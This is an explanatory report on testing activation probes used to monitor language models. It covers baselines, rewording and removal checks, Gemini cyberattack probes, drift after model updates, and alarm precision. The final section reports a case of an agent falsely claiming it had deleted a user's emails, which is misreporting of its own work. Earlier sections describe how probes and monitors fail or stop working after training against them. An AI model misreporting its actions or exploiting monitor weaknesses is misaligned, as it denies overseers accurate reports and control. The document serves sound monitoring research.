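Shuffling the labels within groups is more informative. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between the activations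 and the labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The loan auditor could similarly shuffle her labels among applicants with similar debts to check whether the probe had learned anything beyond the fact that borderline decisions are easy to reverse.

### Running the same probe on an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to probes. The recipe is to give copies of the network random weights, train the same kind of probe on each copy, and count how many copies match the real network. With B random copies,

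p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

One experiment trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT, a language model from 2018, and 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. An untrained layer scrambles its input without erasing it, so a word like "awful" still affects the layer's output. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) makes the more general point that a random layer is a random-feature map of the preceding text, from which a probe can recover parts of any variable. The test used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's later layers were beginning to outperform the random copies, so a larger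 sample might have shown a significant difference.

The interpretation of the comparison depends on which weights are random. For a probe that located place names on the map, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The probe did clearly better on the trained layers than on the random ones, so training had added some geographic information to those layers, but comparing the probe only with guessing would have made it look as if they had added all of it.

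A probe that fails this check may still predict behaviour well, but we can't claim that it detected something the model had computed. A text classifier could probably do the same job without access to the model's weights.

### Rewording the inputs

The checks so far all use the original texts. Rewording those texts can reveal a shortcut that the other checks missed, and negation is the best-known example. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks on late-layer activations of LLaMA 30B to separate true statements from false ones. The training statements covered topics such as cities and animals, and the test statements came from a topic left out of training. They then tested the same kind of probe on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score 0.50.

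| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with other negations in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 (last) | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would score about 0.18 on the negations, since it would be wrong on the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The actual scores fall between 0.18 and chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not elsewhere. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data helped only a little.

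A toy example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose a layer holds two numbers for each statement. The first, h₁, is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second, h₂, equals h₁ for ordinary statements and −h₁ for negated ones. If the training data contains only ordinary statements, the two numbers are always equal, so a probe could fit the data using either or both. It might learn the score h₁ + 2h₂ and classify positive scores as true. A true ordinary statement, (1, 1), scores 3. But a true negated statement, (1, −1), scores −1 and a false negated one, (−1, 1), scores 1, so the probe gets every negated statement wrong.

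*Truth is Universal* explains the failure similarly, with a two-dimensional subspace in which true and false statements separate. A classifier built on this finding reached 94% accuracy on simple statements, so the problem with negation was fixable, but other changes of context also cause errors. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), the sentences around a statement often changed the probes' output even when they should have had no bearing on its truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed, particularly when right and wrong answers came from the same character.

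For a probe that predicts behaviour, the auditor has to rerun the model on each reworded input, because the rewording may change what the model does and therefore the correct label.

### Correcting for the search

Researchers usually train several probes, trying every layer, several ways of combining tokens and a few random seeds, and report the best. Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer, so the figures in the table are more likely to overstate the probes' performance than understate it.

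For example, such a search over 32 layers and two ways of combining tokens compares 64 probes. With 100 positive and 100 negative test cases, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.041. If all 64 probes were useless and their results were independent, the best AUROC would average about 0.60, and the chance that at least one probe passed a 5% significance test would be 96%. The real effect is smaller, though not zero, because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

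The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and report the score on another. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) does this for models of brain recordings. Each feature must also pass a threshold fixed in advance and beat probes trained on shuffled and random targets before further tests. Another remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of probes. With 64 probes, this requires p below 0.0008, and the random-weights test needs at least 1,279 random copies to reach that. It takes less computation to repeat the whole search on each random copy and compare the real network's best result with each copy's best.

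### Why a model may ignore what a probe can read

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read something that plays no part in the model's decisions. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense was useless for telling the answers apart. A probe could still read tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses.

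Most of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When one network started from random embeddings instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. A large language model learns from far more varied text, so its activations probably contain a lot of information that isn't needed for any particular decision.

Belinkov attributes the problem to training the probe after the model, without regard to the model's own task. The review also cites contrary evidence, in which properties that were easier to extract had more influence on a model's predictions. Ease of extraction may therefore suggest that a model uses a property, but it can't establish that it does.

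An encoding probe provides somewhat more information by predicting the activation from a list of properties, whereas an ordinary probe predicts a property from the activation. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use this method, then drop one property and measure how much the error grows. In a speech model, ordinary probes recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but dropping the speech sounds increased the reconstruction error more than dropping the speaker did. The method also works when properties overlap. In BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when the words themselves were already on the list, so a grammar probe there isn't relying only on word identity.

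An encoding probe measures how much of the variation in an activation a property accounts for. Shen and colleagues stress that this is still only a correlation. A property that accounts for a tiny share of the variation could determine the output, and later layers might not use one that accounts for a large share.

### Removing a direction

One way to test for use is to delete the information from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. For a probe with weights w, this means replacing each activation h with

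h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

In the earlier example of customer complaints, w was (2, −1) and message A had the activation (4, 1). This gives w·h = 7 and w·w = 5, so h′ = (4, 1) − 1.4 × (2, −1) = (1.2, 2.4). w·h′ is then 0, and the same calculation would give 0 for every other message, so the probe can no longer distinguish the messages.

A new probe might still find the property along a different direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore kept training new probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any deletion, it did so 94% of the time. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

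| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | After deleting random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
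| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no measurable relation to the damage caused by deleting the property. For example, probes could read phrase boundaries far better than guessing, but deleting that information did no harm. Part of speech clearly matters, since deleting it did much more damage than deleting random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests, because deleting them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30, and random deletion did nearly as much damage.

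Removing a property from a model's representations may also remove information correlated with it, in which case a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the property itself. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This restored word-prediction accuracy for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations.

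The opposite error comes from redundancy. Suppose a model stores a fact in two places and acts if either copy is present. Deleting either copy alone changes nothing, even though the model's action depends entirely on the fact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through this case and argues that such redundancy is common in neural networks. Later layers may also recompute the missing information from other parts of the activation. So a removal that has no effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

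### Steering along a direction

Steering adds the direction instead of deleting it. If this changes the output much more than adding random directions of the same length does, later parts of the network respond to that direction. The model may still not rely on it in ordinary use.

Suppose a loan model's activations contain two numbers. The first records the applicant's religion, but no later layer uses it. The second is zero for every real application, but later layers would respond if it weren't. A probe along the direction (1, 1) predicts religion perfectly because it picks up the first number. Adding that direction to the activations also changes the loan decision, because it makes the second number nonzero. An auditor who saw both results might report that the model discriminates by religion, even though it ignores religion when making decisions.

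Large steering strengths make this more likely, because they push activations outside the range of real inputs. Removing the direction is also inconclusive in this example. If r is the number that records religion, removing the direction (1, 1) turns the activation (r, 0) into (r/2, −r/2). The second number now depends on religion, so the decision may change again. The auditor can guard against this by checking whether the altered activations still look like those of real applications. Here they don't, because the second number is no longer zero.

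Failure to steer isn't conclusive either, because good detectors are often poor steering directions. Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the difference between averages. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the difference between averages was better for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy. The best layer for steering was also sometimes well before the best layer for detection. A researcher who steers only with the best probe at its best layer may therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

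### Does use make a probe more reliable?

A probe may rely on a feature that predicts a model's behaviour without causing it, and its predictions may then fail when inputs change. Similarly, a barometer predicts rain without causing it, but its forecast fails if someone carries it up a mountain, because the pressure falls. Features that the model uses might remain more predictive when inputs change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly.

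They used five tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a drink to". PriceTag asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. RAVEL tests factual recall, MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and UnlearnHP tests instruction following. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this for PriceTag:

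1. Write down an algorithm that solves the task. Here it checks whether the price is above the lower bound, checks whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both hold.
2. Find the part of the activation that holds each intermediate result. To do this, search for a subspace such that swapping its contents between two prompts changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.
3. For a new prompt, copy the contents of that subspace into runs on old prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
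4. If those runs now give the answers that the copied result implies, the model probably used its normal mechanism on the new prompt, and its answer is probably right.

The ordinary probe was a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, trained on right and wrong answers. On familiar prompts it did about as well as counterfactual simulation, with an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90. Their scores diverged when Huang and colleagues altered details that shouldn't affect the answer. The table shows six of the ten alterations and includes the better of the scores based on the model's own output probabilities.

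| Alteration | Ordinary probe | Output probability | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PriceTag, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IOI, names from another language | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, different language | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

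Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten alterations and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Part of the gain comes from reading the right location. An ordinary correctness probe averaged 0.71 across all ten of them when it read the last token and 0.78 when it read the location of the causal variable.

The gains are largest where researchers already know the algorithm, as they do for IOI and PriceTag. MMLU questions have little in common except their multiple-choice format, and on familiar MMLU prompts the method did slightly worse than output probabilities, scoring 0.79 against 0.81. Nobody has written down the algorithm a language model uses to assess a loan application or a patient's symptoms, and any proposed algorithm would need to be checked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which searches of this kind found mechanisms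 even in random networks.

Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's answer to the new prompt, so it can detect an error but not predict one. Huang and colleagues offer an alternative that needs less computation, called value probing. It trains a linear classifier to read the intermediate result and treats low confidence as a sign of error. Value probing can work before the model answers, but it averaged only 0.75 over the ten alterations. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training, which is an advantage when failures are rare.

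For most behaviours that an auditor cares about, the checks that remain practical are these:

| Check | Passing result | Remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only classifier | The probe scores clearly higher on the same split | A stronger text classifier might catch up |
| Random or shuffled labels | Real labels give a much higher score than labels shuffled within groups | The groups may leave out the shortcut that matters |
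| Untrained network | The real network beats nearly all random copies | The trained layers may have added something other than the property |
| Rewording | The score holds under negation and irrelevant changes, with fresh labels | Real inputs may differ in ways nobody tried |
| Correction for search | The chosen probe holds up on data that played no part in choosing it | The new data may share the old data's shortcuts |
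| Removal | Behaviour changes more than after deleting as many random directions | Correlated information may have gone too, and backup copies can hide use |
| Steering | Behaviour shifts more than with random directions of equal length | The direction may act through a route that real inputs never activate |

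## Testing the probe on the inputs and models of deployment

A probe can pass all of these checks on the data its builder collected and still fail after release. Real prompts may be much longer than the test prompts or come from other sources, and the developer may replace the model with a newer version. Google DeepMind had trouble with longer prompts when it built probes for Gemini.

### The Gemini test data

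Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only what the user sends. The training data contained 1,928 short attacks and 1,206 ordinary short prompts, but only 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation and no very long prompts.

The test data covered nine kinds of input. Four were harmless: ordinary short prompts, short security questions that resemble attacks (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked), conversations about security that never turn malicious, and very long prompts full of code. The other five contained attacks, including short, long and multi-turn ones. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a short request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

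Even the ordinary short prompts came from one Google product for training and another for testing. None of the prompts used to choose the threshold were coding questions, while all of the test prompts were. Kramár and colleagues also removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because the request inside matched one in the training data. Otherwise, a probe could have passed the long test by detecting requests it had been trained on.

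To compare probes by a single number, Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average of the error rates on all nine kinds of input. The stated weights were 50 for false-positive rates on ordinary traffic, 2 for false-positive rates on security questions, and 5 for miss rates. With these weights, wrongly flagging an extra 0.1% of ordinary prompts counted as much as missing an extra 1% of attacks. Ordinary traffic had a high weight because attacks are rare in real traffic. However, the published averages fit a weight of 2 on misses, not 5. For the probe they selected, the published error rates give 4.2% with a weight of 5 and 2.6% with a weight of 2, and the paper reports 2.64%. The separate error rates are therefore a safer basis for comparing probes than the averages.

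### Why averaging hides a short passage in a long prompt

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose it gives each of the 100 tokens in a harmful passage a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1, and flags any prompt that averages above 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is (100 × 5 − 100 × 1) / 200 = 2, so the probe flags it. If the same passage is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is (500 − 899,900) / 900,000, or almost exactly −1. The probe misses this prompt because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones, which score as high as before.

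An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. Say each harmful token has 400 times the weight of a harmless one. The short prompt then scores 4.99, close to the maximum of 5. But in the long prompt, the harmful passage has a total weight of 40,000 and the rest has 899,900, so the score is −0.74 and the probe misses the attack.

Kramár and colleagues' redesigned probe takes the weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as its score. A window inside the harmful passage scores 5 however long the prompt is. The table compares this probe with others. Except where stated, all of them were trained only on short and multi-turn prompts.

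| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 sets of weights | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
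| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The attention probe flagged no harmless long prompts because it flagged very few long prompts at all. An auditor who measured only false alarms on long prompts would have rated it the best probe in the table.

Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If a harmless stretch of ten tokens has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 200 tokens has 20 such stretches and a 0.002% chance of a false alarm. A prompt of 900,000 tokens has 90,000 stretches and, if they are independent, an 8.6% chance. This probably explains why the probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging within windows reduces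 the effect of a single odd token.

The published miss rates on long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the selected probe missed seven. With so few misses, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6%. Kramár and colleagues also chose this probe after seeing the test results. Neither problem could explain a fall in the miss rate from 88% to 3%.

Training on long prompts also works, as the table shows, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the training hardware's memory, so the team had to move data in and out during training. The redesigned probe gets most of the benefit without this cost.

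Even with the new design, the selected probe made errors on unfamiliar inputs. It missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when prompted to classify them. Good scores on ordinary traffic also do not hold when people try to defeat the probe.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade combines a classifier that uses little compute, here a probe, with one that uses more, here a language model. The probe allows a request if its score is very low and flags it if the score is very high. Otherwise, the language model reads the request and decides. Kramár and colleagues report that passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. They give the share as about 3% for the same setting in their appendix, so anyone planning such a system would need to measure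 it on their own traffic. A cascade can do better than the language model alone because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

These probes classify users' requests rather than forecast Gemini's behaviour, because their labels record what the user asked for, not what Gemini did. Gemini might refuse a request that the probe misses or, without the safeguard, comply with one that the probe flags. A probe trained to forecast compliance would still have the problem with averaging, because the average is calculated the same way whatever the label. If one sentence in a long loan application changes the model's decision, a probe that averages over the whole application could easily miss it.

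### From invented conversations to real ones

People who build probes often lack real examples of what they want to detect and have to invent them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how well this works. They had GPT-4o write some conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm and some in which it could not. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for these conversations, then tested them on six other datasets, including medical transcripts and mental-health texts. Most of the test data was written by people. The mean AUROC was above 0.91.

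Despite that average, the probes missed many high-stakes cases when false alarms had to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of them, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

The AUROC may also overstate performance on real traffic. GPT-4o rated each test conversation from 1 to 10 for how high the stakes were, and the researchers dropped those rated 4 to 7 and those whose ratings were uncertain. A deployed probe would have to score such conversations too. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for training and testing, so a probe could do well by learning to match GPT-4o's labels, even where those labels are wrong. This is less worrying because people who labelled a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

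Single words caused some of the errors. The probe gave a high score to a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and a low score after the researchers removed the word "emergency". They had already filtered the training data with a word-based classifier to make such shortcuts less likely.

Averaging worked well on these datasets, unlike in the Gemini tests. Probes that took a plain or weighted average over all the tokens did better overall than those that took a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole context. A request for a cyberattack, however, can fit in one sentence. The builder therefore has to consider whether evidence of the behaviour is likely to be spread through the text or concentrated in one place, and then test both kinds of input.

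Adding just 32 labelled real conversations from the same source as the test data to the training data improved the probes a lot. The invented conversations were still useful when 256 real ones were available. A builder who can label only a small sample of deployment data should therefore train on some of it and keep the rest for testing.

### When the developer changes the model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of a model. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, changes how the model computes its activations, so the probe's weights may no longer fit them.

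In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this on four base models, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. On each, he trained a probe to separate unsafe prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?", from safe ones containing the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model, and a distilled model made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

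The base models' AUROCs ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. They changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the chat models. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

A rotation of this size does less damage than it seems to. If safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and the probe points θ degrees away from the line between their centres, it keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them. For two bell-shaped sets of scores, the effect on AUROC is

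new AUROC = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(old AUROC))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUROC of 0.930, and the rotation was 35.1 degrees. Φ⁻¹(0.930) is 1.476 and cos 35.1° is 0.818, so the formula gives Φ(1.207) = 0.886. The old probe did slightly better than that, at 0.897. Movement of the activations at right angles to the probe's weights leaves its score unchanged, and part of the rotation may have been of this kind.

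The probes transferred less well between datasets than between models. On a separate collection of prompts, the four base-model probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. They flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts, so a probe's false alarm rate can change even when its AUROC holds up.

### How scores can shift while the AUROC stays the same

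Suppose that, in the earlier example of customer complaints, an update adds 4 to the score of every message. The order of the messages is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But with the threshold still at 0, the probe now flags five of the six messages instead of three, and its false-positive rate rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in 16 updates to public models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and left both the probe and the threshold unchanged after the update. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which brought the total to 18 results. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of these and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC did not change by more than 0.0058 in any of them.

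In the worst case, an update from a base model to a chat model raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. An update from one version of a Mistral chat model to the next reduced the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer who monitored only the AUROC would have missed both problems.

Shire and Kim corrected the false alarms by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and using the probe's scores on them to reset the threshold, which needs no new labels. This brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% in all nine cases where they tried it, but it doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. After the update with the highest false-positive rate, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before.

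Other updates also damage the ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied 12 kinds of change to two open models and tested probes for harmful requests, high stakes, private information and prompts the model should refuse. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more for at most 3.3% of probes. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small additions to the model's weights, and its variants lowered it by that much for between 43% and 54% of probes. Across all the changes, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those for prompts the model should refuse.

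The information had mostly survived these updates, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model, learning a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the mapped activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70.

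It is unclear why Duan found so much more damage to the ranking than Tsatsos or Shire and Kim did. This may be because Duan's probes read only the last token, while the others averaged over several tokens or the whole prompt, and averaging may cancel out some of the changes. Some of Duan's updates also retrained how the model handles private information, the subject of the most fragile probes. No study has isolated these causes, so a developer can't tell from the type of update alone whether a probe still works. Training a model to lower a probe's score is a special case. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a fixed probe stopped working after such training, but probes refitted after each update could still detect harmfulness.

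Labels for a model's behaviour can also become wrong when the model is updated, because the new version may refuse a request that the old one complied with. The auditor therefore has to run the new version on the test inputs and label its behaviour again, even if the old probe can still read the activations. Tsatsos, Duan, and Shire and Kim could keep their old labels because they labelled whether requests were harmful, and a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it.

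*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict a model's success on benchmark questions while the model is still in training. A probe of one design, trained 200,000 steps into the model's training, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the finished model. The AUROC of another design fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later versions of the model. So a probe can remain predictive after a good deal of further training, but this depends on its design.

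### Holding out whole kinds of data

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how far a random split overstates a probe's performance on unfamiliar kinds of input. He combined 18 datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, and trained linear probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with random splits. When he held out each dataset in turn for testing and trained on the rest, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

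The probes could partly rely on recognising a prompt's source. A classifier trained on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time, and many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. The combined figure also covers widely different results. On one collection of attacks left out of training, the probe caught 98.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and none on the small Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on the source, and none closed the gap.

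Anyone building or auditing a probe can use the same approach:

1. List the ways in which deployment inputs may differ from the collected data, such as source, format, length, language and number of turns. For the loan auditor, forms and letters are different kinds of input.
2. Put every text into a group for each of these differences. Keep near-copies and texts built from the same original together. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical system prompts.
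3. Leave out one group at a time and train on the rest. Choose the layer, the way of combining tokens and the threshold without looking at the missing group.
4. If the probe is meant to forecast behaviour, run the deployment version of the model on the missing group and label what it does.
5. Report the miss rate and the false-positive rate for each group, with the number of cases behind them. If a probe misses none of 100 attacks, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.
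6. Give the same test to a text-only classifier, group by group.
7. Keep one kind of input, preferably a sample of real deployment data, away from all of these steps until the design is final, and test on it once.
8. After every change to the model, score the stored test inputs again. If the ranking has held but the scores have moved, reset the threshold. If the ranking has got worse, refit the probe and repeat the test.

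This only works if the groups are different enough. Fomin warns that leaving out one dataset understates the problem if a remaining dataset was made in much the same way. The auditor should then leave out the whole category, such as every prompt with instructions hidden in a document, instead of just one dataset from it.

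## Turning probe scores into alarms and estimated rates

Using a probe as an alarm requires choosing a threshold and deciding what happens when a score exceeds it. How well the alarm works depends on the probe's sensitivity and false-positive rate at that threshold, and on the base rate (how common the behaviour is among the cases the probe screens).

### A high AUROC with few detections

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that mislead users about what they have done. The study used 257 everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and added pressures such as threats or usage limits to make 477 variants. Nine models attempted the tasks. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the ones the user wanted gone. Another language model compared each agent's reports with the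 record of its actions and labelled the run as deceptive or not.

The researchers trained probes on activations from layer 27 of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read transcripts of Gemini's runs. Each run's score was the highest score of any token the agent had written. Because a second model was reading finished transcripts, the results concern how well the probes recognise deception in a text, not how well they forecast what Gemini will do.

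The table shows results for a probe trained on false claims and for an alarm that also uses probes for concealment and evasive wording. The researchers set each threshold by the share of harmless turns it flagged, where a turn is one step of a run.

| | False claims | All three kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Deceptive runs caught, 1% of harmless turns flagged | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 7 of 39 (17.9%) |
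| Deceptive runs caught, 2% of harmless turns flagged | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 14 of 39 (35.9%) |
| Deceptive runs caught, 5% of harmless turns flagged | 37 of 37 (100%) | 29 of 39 (74.4%) |

An AUROC of 0.979 means that a deceptive run scores higher, on average, than 97.9% of the 295 harmless runs and lower than only about six. But a threshold high enough to exclude those six would also exclude many of the deceptive runs. The AUROC barely reflects this loss, because the six account for only 2% of the comparisons used to calculate it.

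### How many alarms are true

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 runs is deceptive and that the false-positive rates applied to whole runs. Then 100,000 runs would include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe for false claims would give these results:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
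| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |

A stricter threshold usually makes alarms more trustworthy. Here, moving from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the true ones, so a smaller share of the alarms is true. The general rule is

odds that an alarm is true = odds of the behaviour × sensitivity / false-positive rate

At the 2% threshold, sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate is 28.4. If one run in a thousand is deceptive, multiplying 28.4 by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of 0.028 that an alarm is true, or a probability of about 3%. In the test data, about one run in nine was deceptive, so at the same threshold 21 of about 27 alarms would be true, or 78%. A builder who reported the 78% would badly mislead anyone whose traffic contains one deceptive run in a thousand.

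Whether a precision of 2.8% is good enough depends on what an alarm does. A reviewer who reads only the flagged runs would read about 2% of the traffic and find 57% of the deceptive runs, much better than reading at random. But if each alarm stopped the agent, the system would interrupt 35 harmless runs for every deceptive one. A language model could recheck the alarms first, as in the cascades for Gemini. For half of the probe's own alarms to be correct at this base rate, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.057%, with no loss of sensitivity.

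### From turns to whole runs

The calculation above is too favourable because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to each turn, so the chance of a false alarm grows over a run, as it does over a long prompt. With 20 independent turns, about a third of harmless runs (1 − 0.98²⁰) would raise an alarm, and only 0.17% of alarms would be true.

Turns in the same run are unlikely to be independent, though. If one harmless turn scores high because of the topic, its neighbours probably do too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold without assuming independence. With n turns and a false-positive rate of p per turn, the false-positive rate per run is at least p and at most n × p. For 20 turns at 2%, this is between 2% and 40%.

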